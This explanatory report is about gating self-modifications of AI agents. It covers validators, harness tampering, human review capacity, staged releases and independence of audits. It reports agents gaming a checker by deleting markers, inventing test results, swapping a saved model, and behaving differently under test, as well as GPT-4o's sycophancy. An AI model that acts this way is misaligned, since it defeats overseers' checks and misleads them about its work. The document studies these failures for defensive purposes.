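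One version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the fault remained but the checking function could no longer detect an invented call. Another version reduced the fault without gaming the score and got 1.67. A gate that accepted the highest score would have installed the unrepaired version.

Zhang and colleagues found that such gaming was more common when the agent could see the checking functions, though they give no counts. In this case the function was hidden and unchanged, but it relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. Protection therefore has to cover everything the validator reads. The software that runs the tools could have kept a separate log for the validator to compare with the model's claims.

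Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, group the places that need protection according to their role in the improvement process. The harness is the software around the model. The table gives an example of what can go wrong at each place.

| Role | What the software does | Possible failure if the proposer can edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Runs the candidate | The test conditions are not the agreed ones |
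| Evaluation | Turns the results into scores | The score measures something else |
| Selection | Accepts or rejects | A candidate that should fail goes through |
| Recording | Stores versions and results | The saved score differs from the measured one |
| Propagation | Supplies versions and memory to later rounds | The next round starts from the wrong version |

If an agent must be able to edit part of this software, a second model can inspect each edit. To test such auditors, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol add pairs of edits to real changes from three self-improving systems. The two edits in each pair were in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke a rule. The auditors had to find the harmful edits.

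| Auditor | Harmful edits found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The trained Qwen model found most of the harmful edits by flagging almost every edit. Luna was much more selective and cost little, but its warnings would still need checking. If 100 out of 1,000 edits were harmful, Luna would flag about 75 of them and 57 of the 900 harmless ones, so more than 40% of its warnings would be false.

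Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit published records of real runs. It flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine and 73.6% of rounds of HyperAgents, compared with 18.3% for AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows. Nobody has confirmed these findings individually, so they are a reason to look closely at these systems but not a measured rate of tampering. A round can contain many edits, which gives Luna many chances to raise a false alarm. Luna also belongs to the same model family as the generator of the planted edits, so it may have done better in testing than it does on real edits. The findings don't show whether any tampering was intentional, because the definition of tampering depends only on what an edit changes.

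Pu and colleagues recommend that the candidate be unable to modify whatever gives final approval, grants permissions or restores earlier versions. They infer this from known cases of tampering and say it still needs testing. Under this arrangement, an agent can suggest a better test, but someone else has to approve it.

### When the evaluator is meant to change

A fixed validator can become outdated, and some tasks have no good test to begin with. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) therefore let the evaluators improve alongside the agents they judge. The software that calculates scores and runs the process stays fixed. The search is divided into periods called epochs:

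1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents that depend on it.
2. The system also develops rival evaluators and scores them on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as human grades.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it has a higher score on that set. A tie keeps the current one.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every stored result that depended on the old evaluator and scores old agents again when it needs them.

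The comparison uses a cautious score, so that an evaluator cannot win with a few lucky verdicts. If an evaluator has been right S times and wrong F times, its score is

5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F),

where Beta is a standard distribution for an unknown success rate. An evaluator that is right in 9 of 10 cases scores about 0.64, and one that is right in 90 of 100 scores about 0.84.

A replacement can still be slightly worse than its predecessor. Iacob and colleagues prove that if each estimate is within η of the evaluator's true accuracy on the fixed set, choosing the evaluator with the highest estimate can lose at most 2η in accuracy. If the estimates are off by up to 2 percentage points, a new evaluator could be up to 4 points worse.

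The known answers also have to resemble the work that the evaluator will judge. For paper reviewing, they were real decisions to accept or reject papers. A reviewer developed with an earlier method accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues treat this as bias, although no people judged which of the AI-written papers deserved acceptance.

To correct the reviewer, the researchers collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29% to 31% of the AI-written ones. It agreed with the real decisions 80% of the time, on a set where people had accepted half the papers. These figures imply that it rejected nearly 40% of the papers that people had accepted and accepted only about 2% of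 those they had rejected. The correction made the acceptance rates similar but led to many false rejections.

Results that rest on AI reviewers alone are hard to interpret. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of papers by the best AI writer from this system, compared with 21.8% for a writer developed with a fixed evaluator. But individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the best writer's papers, so the choice of reviewer made more difference than the choice of writer. The evidence is stronger for coding, where the scores come from tests. The system's coding agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent developed with a fixed evaluator.

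Pu and colleagues propose a check for any change of evaluator. The operator keeps a set of frozen candidates and scores all of them with the old evaluator, the new one and a protected reference that neither the agent nor the evaluators can influence. Because the candidates do not change, any difference in their scores comes from the evaluators. Suppose an airline has 100 frozen versions of its agent and the reference accepts 40 of them:

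| Frozen versions | Accepted by old evaluator | Accepted by new evaluator |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 that the reference accepts | 36 | 39 |
| 60 that the reference rejects | 14 | 31 |
| All 100 | 50 | 70 |

The acceptance rate has risen from 50% to 70% although no agent has improved. The new evaluator accepts three more good versions, but also 17 more bad ones. Comparing the two evaluators only with each other would show that they disagree, but not which is right.

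This research proposal has no results of its own yet, but Pu and colleagues cite an experiment that shows the need for a reference. Researchers let an evaluator and an agent's skills change together, and when they removed the fixed points of comparison, the evaluator passed almost every report. The reference can be wrong or out of date, so an operator should have people review it separately from the improvement process.

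### The proposer cannot learn what the gate measures

Hiding the test questions only partly protects a check, because the agents that Chen and colleagues tested could fit their methods to a benchmark from the scores alone. An agent can also learn from error messages, logs and reasons for rejection.

The agent that proposes changes still needs some feedback to find faults, so Iacob and colleagues divide their cases into three sets. The agent can see results on the first set. They use the second to decide which versions and evaluators to keep, and leave the third unused until the search is over. The airline could likewise let its agent study one set of simulated calls, use a second to decide which changes pass the gate, and keep a third for a final measurement.

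Pu and colleagues point out that acceptance decisions are feedback too, which is why the third set is necessary. They recommend running the final tests on disposable copies of the system and withholding the results from the improvement process. If the system is an agent with a memory, testing a disposable copy also keeps the agent from carrying the test questions into its next version.

### The proposer's account is not evidence

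A validator that trusts the text submitted with a change can be misled by it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model invented test results, listing the tests by name, giving a running time and explaining what each result proved. A reviewer who read only that account would have had good reason to approve the change.

The validator should run the tests itself, on equipment that the proposer does not control, and use the resulting log. Pu and colleagues note that reviewers of automated research often have to assess an account from the agent that ran the experiments, calculated the scores and wrote the report. Rerunning the final test may not solve this problem, because a bad procedure can produce a result that is repeatable. If the airline agent claims that its correction reduced wrongful cancellations, the validator should count the cancellations in the booking database.

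Repeated statements can look like independent support. An agent might save a customer's claim, summarise it in a second note and cite both in its proposal. Pu and colleagues describe a method that counts records from the same source once. The method works only if the source labels are correct. A reviewing model may also follow instructions in the material it checks, so the gate should treat that material as data and take its rules from elsewhere.

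The explanation of an edit can still help the validator choose tests, and if it doesn't match the actual edit, that is a good reason to hold the change for a closer look.

### The installed version is the tested one

A correct verdict offers no protection if the operator then installs something other than what was checked. Pu and colleagues mention an unauthorised swap of a saved model in PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train other models. A mismatch can also be accidental, for example if the airline tests its new prompt with one set of tools and installs it with another.

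An operator can guard against this with digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. The gate stores the fingerprints of the weights, prompt, tools, skills and code it tested, along with the tests, the results and the decision. The installation software checks the files it is about to install against the stored fingerprints and stops if any differ. The proposer must not be able to change either the stored fingerprints or the software that compares them.

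Rerunning a few tests after installation is a weaker safeguard. Pu and colleagues report that a coding agent's ordinary tests caught only 25.3% of revisions that changed its behaviour. Test suites designed to detect such changes still caught only 59.9%, with false alarms on 4.0% of revisions that changed nothing.

Matching files do not ensure matching behaviour, because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. A passed check is therefore evidence of how the system behaves under test conditions, not a guarantee of how it behaves in use. Tests that closely resemble ordinary work reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it.

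An agent that stores notes also stops matching its tested version after its first conversation. The operator can keep fingerprints of the fixed parts and periodically retest the agent with its current memory. The retest needs to cover the whole agent, not just the memory, because the parts can depend on each other. In one study that Pu and colleagues cite, a model trained together with a particular set of skills became vulnerable to later changes in those skills, even though its weights stayed the same.

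## Which changes can take effect without a person's approval

Even a well-protected gate needs a policy on which corrections require a person's approval. If every change has to wait for a person, known faults take longer to fix. Wang and Qi, who work for the company whose platform they study, propose a rule for when a correction can take effect without that approval.

### A rule with two conditions

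Under the rule, a correction may take effect without a person's approval only if the operator has measured the validator's reliability, found it high enough, and kept the old version. Otherwise, a person decides. The table shows where Wang and Qi place the corrections their platform makes.

| Validator's reliability | Old version kept | Old version gone |
|---|---|---|
| Measured and high enough | Unattended: edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills | A person decides |
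| Low or unmeasured | A person decides: weight updates | A person decides: retraining with no saved copy |

Even a reliable validator sometimes approves a bad change, which is hard to reverse if the old version is gone. The proposer would have to write a new change that restores the old behaviour, and the validator that approved the bad change would have to judge the new one too. Easy rollback does not make up for an unreliable validator, because the agent would keep changing without getting better.

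Weight updates fail only the first condition, because the platform can switch back to earlier weights. A language-model judge validates them, and Wang and Qi found that this kind of judge could stop working unnoticed. They ran experiments only on prompt edits, and their verdicts on weight updates, tools and skills follow from the definitions.

### Measuring a validator's strength

The measure of reliability that Wang and Qi use, the correlation with a trusted check described earlier, is the Matthews correlation. They call it the validator's strength:

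strength = (GA × BR − GR × BA) ÷ √((GA + BA)(GA + GR)(BR + BA)(BR + GR)).

GA and GR are the numbers of good cases the validator accepts and rejects, and BA and BR are the same counts for bad cases. For the airline judge described earlier, this gives (30 × 38 − 8 × 4) ÷ 1,580, or 0.70.

Accuracy can rank validators in the wrong order. Suppose 90 of 100 corrections are good:

| Validator | Good accepted | Bad rejected | Accuracy | Strength |
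|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Examines each change | 80 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 88% | 0.54 |

The validator that accepts everything is more accurate, but its verdict carries no information. (The formula gives 0 ÷ 0 for it, which by convention counts as 0.)

The judge's strength of 0.70 is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 1.00, because its mistakes came from only three of the 20 tasks. Strength also doesn't show which kind of mistake a validator makes. A program that compared the agent's actions with a list of expected ones scored 0.67, almost the same as the judge, but it accepted 21% of bad attempts, compared with 10% for the judge. Wang and Qi suggest a separate limit on false acceptances, since only these mistakes let a harmful change through.

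### A gate that fails without an error

In their own platform, Wang and Qi found the clearest case for measuring strength. Before the platform retrains a model, a language-model judge scores the training examples for diversity from 0 to 1. Its instructions are to reward examples that come from many starting tasks and penalise sets dominated by a few of them.

In the version then in use, the second instruction had no effect on the judge's score. The judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or more than four-fifths. The score was the same when Wang and Qi removed every mention of this imbalance from the prompt. The platform had treated the gate as working because it always returned a score.

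Nine of the 37 configurations gave the same score at every level of imbalance, and none reported an error. All nine used the smallest of the three judge models, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone is weak evidence that the small model was at fault. However, the two larger models did respond to imbalance when given identical inputs. Small changes also affected whether the failure occurred. For one agent, the small model judged imbalance well when the examples came from three starting tasks, but gave constant scores when they came from four, five or eight.

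Two inexpensive tests expose this kind of failure:

- **Delete the signal.** Remove the property that the gate should judge and see whether the score changes. This took Wang and Qi 40 calls to the model. For the airline agent, a tester could cut the confirmation question out of a set of conversations and check that the judge marks them down.
- **Check the settings.** For each setting the gate relies on, such as a required output format, send an input whose answer would differ if the setting had no effect. Three of theirs failed. In one case the company's own software dropped the required format before passing the request on.

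Deleting the signal shows that the judge responds to a property, but not that it responds correctly. Both tests need repeating after any change to the model, prompt or settings, and a strength measured before the change is no longer valid.

Wang and Qi repaired the gate by instructing the judge to score a set no higher than 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of its examples. The judge then followed this rule in all 16 settings where it applied. But the prompt already stated each task's share as a number, so a short program could have enforced the rule without a judge.

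### What a rollback restores

To test the second condition, Wang and Qi compared two ways of undoing a prompt edit. Agents and simulated customers behave slightly differently each time, so Wang and Qi first ran the unchanged agent twice. It got the same result on 95% of the 20 test tasks. After they edited the prompt and then restored the stored version, the agent again matched its original results on 95% of the tasks. This was expected because the restored prompt was identical to the original, but it gives a baseline for the harder case.

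They then hid the old prompt and had a model write a change to undo the edit, as an operator with no saved copy would have to do. Three such attempts matched the original results on 75%, 83% and 90% of 30 training tasks, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent on the same tasks. The gate rejected all three, so these figures show what would have happened if it had accepted them. The three were also close rewrites of one another, so they are weak evidence about other ways of reconstructing a prompt. The results support saving a copy of the prompt before editing it, which takes only a text file.

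Restoring a stored copy of the agent does not undo what the agent did in the meantime. Each prompt edit changed the results of 24% to 28% of tasks, while rerunning the unchanged agent changed 8%. The edits altered an estimated 17% of outcomes beyond this normal variation, with an interval of 8% to 27%. Because the benchmark counts only passes and failures, Wang and Qi treat the 17% as a minimum and recommend tracking lasting actions, such as refunds, where the agent's tools carry them out.

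The rule itself does not limit this damage. A prompt edit meets the second condition as long as the old prompt is on file, even if the edit changes a third of all outcomes.

### Whether stronger validators choose better changes

The rule assumes that a weak validator lets worse changes through. Wang and Qi tested this by randomly reversing some of the trusted verdicts to create validators of different strengths. They then used each validator to choose among eight versions of the airline agent. At a strength of 1, the chosen version's success rate matched what a perfect validator would have reached. As strength fell to about 0, the success rate dropped by 6.7 points.

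This trend was not statistically significant, and a second set of tasks, in retail, showed no trend. The candidates were too similar for the experiment to reveal much, since choosing at random would have lost only 6.9 points on average. Wang and Qi estimate that they would have needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20. The assumption is still reasonable, because a verdict unrelated to quality cannot help anyone choose, but the experiment adds little support for it.

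It also doesn't show how strong a validator must be. Losses began to grow at a strength of 0.41, 0.49 or 0.56, depending on how many runs the gate averaged for each candidate. The interval for the judge's measured strength starts at 0.36, so even this validator might be too weak. Operators have to decide how large a loss they can tolerate, then find the strength that keeps losses within that limit on their own tasks.

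### Review when changes outnumber reviewers

The rule relies on a person whenever a condition fails, but it sets no standard for how reliable that person must be. Evidence from software teams suggests that people don't have enough attention to keep up as the number of AI-written changes grows.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues usually review). By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers.

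| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. People were therefore commenting on more changes than before, but on a smaller share of the total. Approval without comment is only a rough sign of inattention, since some reviewers may have read a change carefully and found nothing to say.

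The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, and bug fixes were no more likely to follow AI-written changes once He and colleagues adjusted for how busy their authors were. The lost reviews may not have been catching much. But these measures miss unnoticed faults and code that has become harder to maintain, and He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also studied a single company with no limit on AI spending, and most of the changes were to ordinary software.

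Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written pull requests got no review, and another in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The drop was sharper for people who run fleets of agents. Colleagues reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes, compared with about 50% in early 2024.

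Adding AI reviewers may not remove the difficulty of handling more changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that it does, although the teams with the most work may have adopted AI review first. An AI reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the proposer.

### Approval by habit

People who do look at a request often approve it by reflex. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after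 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why the classifier was becoming the default in its own product. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. The article does not give the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked in the experiment. Still, the human result is poor. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which users refuse requests in general, their strength on an equal mix of harmless and dangerous commands would be about 0.19.

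Expertise only partly protects reviewers from automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

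Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions from ChatGPT still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound ones. Warnings can help somewhat. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians, some of whom saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion. Those who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so a mistake that all the models shared could have received a green rating.

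These experiments concern commands and diagnoses, and people may read a correction to an AI system more closely. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that people examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones, although some of those rejections will be matters of taste. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that referring five actions a day to a person can be safer than referring 500, because the person will approve most of the 500 without reading them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft wants only high-impact or uncertain actions to go to a person, and both Perplexity and Anthropic describe approval fatigue as a central weakness.

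So the airline should require a person's approval for changes to the refund rules or the model's weights, but not for every change of wording. If the queue still grows too long, the operator should keep the current version and accept the delay, because automatic approval would defeat the purpose of requiring review by a person.

Failure in human review can also go unnoticed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem oversight saturation and notes that it can exist long before any particular failure gets through. The diversity gate failed in much the same way, because it kept returning normal-looking scores. An operator can test reviewers as Wang and Qi tested the judge, by occasionally submitting a correction with a known fault, keeping it out of the live system, and counting how often reviewers catch such faults. These tests may also keep reviewers in practice,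 which matters if, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires.

### Releasing a change to a few users first

An approved correction can go to a small share of users first while the rest stay on the current version. This is called a staged release, or canary release. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a company that starts new versions of its agent on 1% to 5% of traffic and monitors satisfaction, errors and transfers to staff. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back immediately if results get worse.

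A prompt change at Anthropic shows why tests before release may not be enough. On 16 April 2026, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make its answers shorter. It removed the instruction four days later, after finding that it hurt code quality in combination with other prompt changes. InfoQ (2026) reports that employees had been using different builds from the public and that the company's tests were too narrow. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Two other faulty changes had reached different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic now plans to release changes gradually if they could affect the model's intelligence. OpenAI also withdrew a faulty GPT-4o update in 2025.

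A small drop is hard to detect in a short trial. Suppose the airline agent resolves 80% of 10,000 calls a day, and the candidate takes 5% of them, or 500. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the airline needs about 1,300 calls handled by the candidate, which takes nearly three days. It could detect a fall to 70% within a few hours. If the candidate took only 1% of the calls, detecting the fall to 77% would take about 12 days.

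The smaller audience also limits the damage that a rollback can't repair. Over three days, the candidate would handle 1,500 calls instead of 30,000. If it changed 17% of outcomes, as the edits in Wang and Qi's experiment did, about 255 customers would get a different result, instead of 5,100.

A customer whose booking the agent wrongly cancels may be satisfied with a quick call and discover the mistake at the airport weeks later. If the trial measured only satisfaction and call length, the faulty version would then look better, so the airline should also count cancellations that have no recorded "yes" in the booking database.

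*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a correction become permanent only after it passes a trial. The operator sets the conditions for stopping the trial in advance and names someone with the authority to stop it. If the agent changes again during the trial, the new version counts as a new candidate. For agents that can alter records, the preferred trial is either a shadow mode, in which the candidate receives real requests but its actions have no effect, or one in which a person approves each action.

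Shadow mode protects customers but gives weaker evidence about conversations. If the incumbent cancels a booking at once and the shadow candidate would have asked first, the customer never hears the question, and the airline doesn't learn whether the candidate would have obeyed a "no".

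## Who runs the check: developers, outside evaluators and regulators

An airline that runs its own trial of a new prompt decides what to measure, pays the people who read the results and sets the date when the trial ends. Even careful reviewers may feel pressure to approve the change because their employer wants it. An outside body avoids some of that pressure, but how much depends on who hires it, who pays it and who can ignore its findings.

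### Three kinds of independence

The usual definitions of independence come from IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) divides independence into three parts. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in building the software and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own test tools or, if they have to share the developers' tools, first make sure those tools don't hide errors. Managerial independence means a separate organisation runs the check, chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means somebody outside the development organisation controls the budget, so the developers can't cut a check short by spending its money elsewhere.

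IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition, and NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* uses the same three parts. NASA requires an independent check of the software in every human spaceflight project, every project that costs more than $1 billion, and some smaller ones. One NASA facility does this work unless the agency approves another provider. A project that needs the check but gets no money from the programme has to pay for it or obtain a formal waiver.

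The facility belongs to the same agency as the projects it checks. Checkers can be independent in this sense and still share an employer with the project team, as long as they have their own chain of command and budget. The facility has no power to stop a launch. According to the handbook, it gives its conclusions to the project team and other interested parties to inform their decisions.

An AI developer that checks its own model updates can fall short on technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence suffers if the evaluation team measures the model with the same signals used to train it, because a fault in those signals will affect both the model and its score. Managerial independence suffers if the team reports to the executive who promised the release date. Financial independence suffers if the same manager allocates processors to testing and to the next training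 run, because a thorough test may need processors that the training run also needs.

IEEE describes five common arrangements and rates each on the three parts:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | An organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
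| Integrated | A separate organisation that works beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who mainly check that colleagues follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations and standards generally require the classical form of independent check where an error could kill people, make a mission fail or do great social or financial damage. An airline's AI agent that sometimes cancels the wrong booking would not cause harm that serious, so an internal check might be enough if the validator's accuracy has been measured well. A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult about their health is harder to classify.

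### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one of its own failed checks in unusual detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains how OpenAI's checks failed to stop the update.

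The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The combined model then went through these checks:

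| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored test sets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
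| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage flattery, but it had not yet made its research on related problems part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

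OpenAI then had to weigh good scores against a vague warning. It released the model because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

User ratings had been used both to reward the model in training and as one of the measures in the user trial. A model that has learned to please people will do well in a trial that measures whether people are pleased, so the trial was poor evidence against the fault that training had made more likely. The testers' impressions were vague but more valuable than they seemed, because they did not come from user ratings, yet the process did not require OpenAI to act on them.

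An outside evaluator given only the test scores and trial results would probably have approved the update too. To do better, the evaluator would have needed its own test for sycophancy or the authority to delay the release until someone had investigated the testers' doubts.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI watched the results over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for up to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

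OpenAI changed its approval process so that behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can block a release, as safety problems already could. It committed to blocking releases on the basis of indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when the user trial looks good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy and would in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

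These changes mainly address technical independence, since they bring in new evidence and give more weight to people who use the model directly. Managerial and financial independence are unchanged, because OpenAI still runs the tests, pays for them and makes the decisions. The volunteers come from outside OpenAI, but the users in the original trial liked the faulty model, and volunteers may like the next faulty one for the same reason.

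### Change plans agreed with a regulator

An outsider can control part of the decision without reviewing every change, as the regulation of medical software shows. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, the FDA can instead approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

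The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The December 2024 edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out what each part should contain:

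1. The description lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often they will occur, whether software or people will install them, and whether every device will get the same change.
2. The protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass marks, which the manufacturer has to fix beforehand.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

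A plan can cover changes such as retraining on new data or supporting a new model of scanner, but it has to keep the device within its intended use. A similar plan for the airline agent might allow new wording for the confirmation question, provided that simulated calls produce no unconfirmed cancellations. It would not cover giving the agent permission to issue refunds.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer tests each change itself. The test data should be separate from the training data and generally come from different sites. If a change misses its pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not install the change. The FDA does not intend to reassess whether changes made under the plan were adequate. When the manufacturer next seeks authorisation for something the plan doesn't cover, it summarises the changes made since the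 last authorisation.

The regulator controls the rule, while the manufacturer produces the evidence and applies the rule. The manufacturer, rather than the software, judges the correction, so it is still assessing its own product. The advance agreement still matters because it stops the manufacturer from lowering the pass mark after seeing a disappointing result. Departing from the plan would generally make the device unlawful to sell, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain a court order.

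A manufacturer may repeat a failed test if its own analysis finds a cause unrelated to the plan, which leaves room for leniency. A manufacturer that looked harder for such causes after failures than after successes would get extra chances to pass by luck.

The protocol should also compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which prevents the simplest kind of bio-creep. These two comparisons do not fully protect later gains, unlike the policies of Feng and colleagues that compare a candidate with every approved version. For example, suppose the plan allows a loss of up to 5 points against either version. If good updates raise a score from 70 to 80 and the next five updates each lower it by 2 points, all five pass both comparisons even though they return the score to 70.

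The FDA's method suits software with a narrow purpose, such as reading one kind of scan. ChatGPT has no such narrow purpose, and OpenAI could hardly have listed every way its tone might change. A plan with only the tests OpenAI already used would not have stopped the sycophantic update.

### What happens when the audited party pays

Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer checks itself. An outside auditor seems safer unless the audited company chooses and pays it, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested how much this matters.

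The state already required certain factories to have their pollution audited every year. The factories hired private auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the state's environmental regulator. The trial covered 473 factories. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed the terms in several ways:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
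- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent staff revisited some factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the repeat measurements.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at factories under the usual arrangement, to compare the auditors' reports with more reliable readings. Auditors there reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true share was 59%. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors missed 52 of every 59 violations, a false-acceptance rate of about 88%. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings wrongly showed a factory as compliant, and many reported values were just below the legal limit.

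The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest firms. Pollution at the factories with the new terms also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop at the worst polluters.

An auditor chosen and paid by the factory it audited was therefore not independent in practice, although it was a separate company. In IEEE's terms, the auditors had technical independence, because they had not built or run the factories, but they lacked financial independence. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the new source of pay, because it also changed how auditors were assigned and added repeat measurements. A reform that copied only one of these changes might achieve less.

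The auditors also had no power to close a factory, but the regulator did, so an honest report could have consequences for a factory that kept polluting. An outsider who can only report may be enough if somebody else is ready to act on the report.

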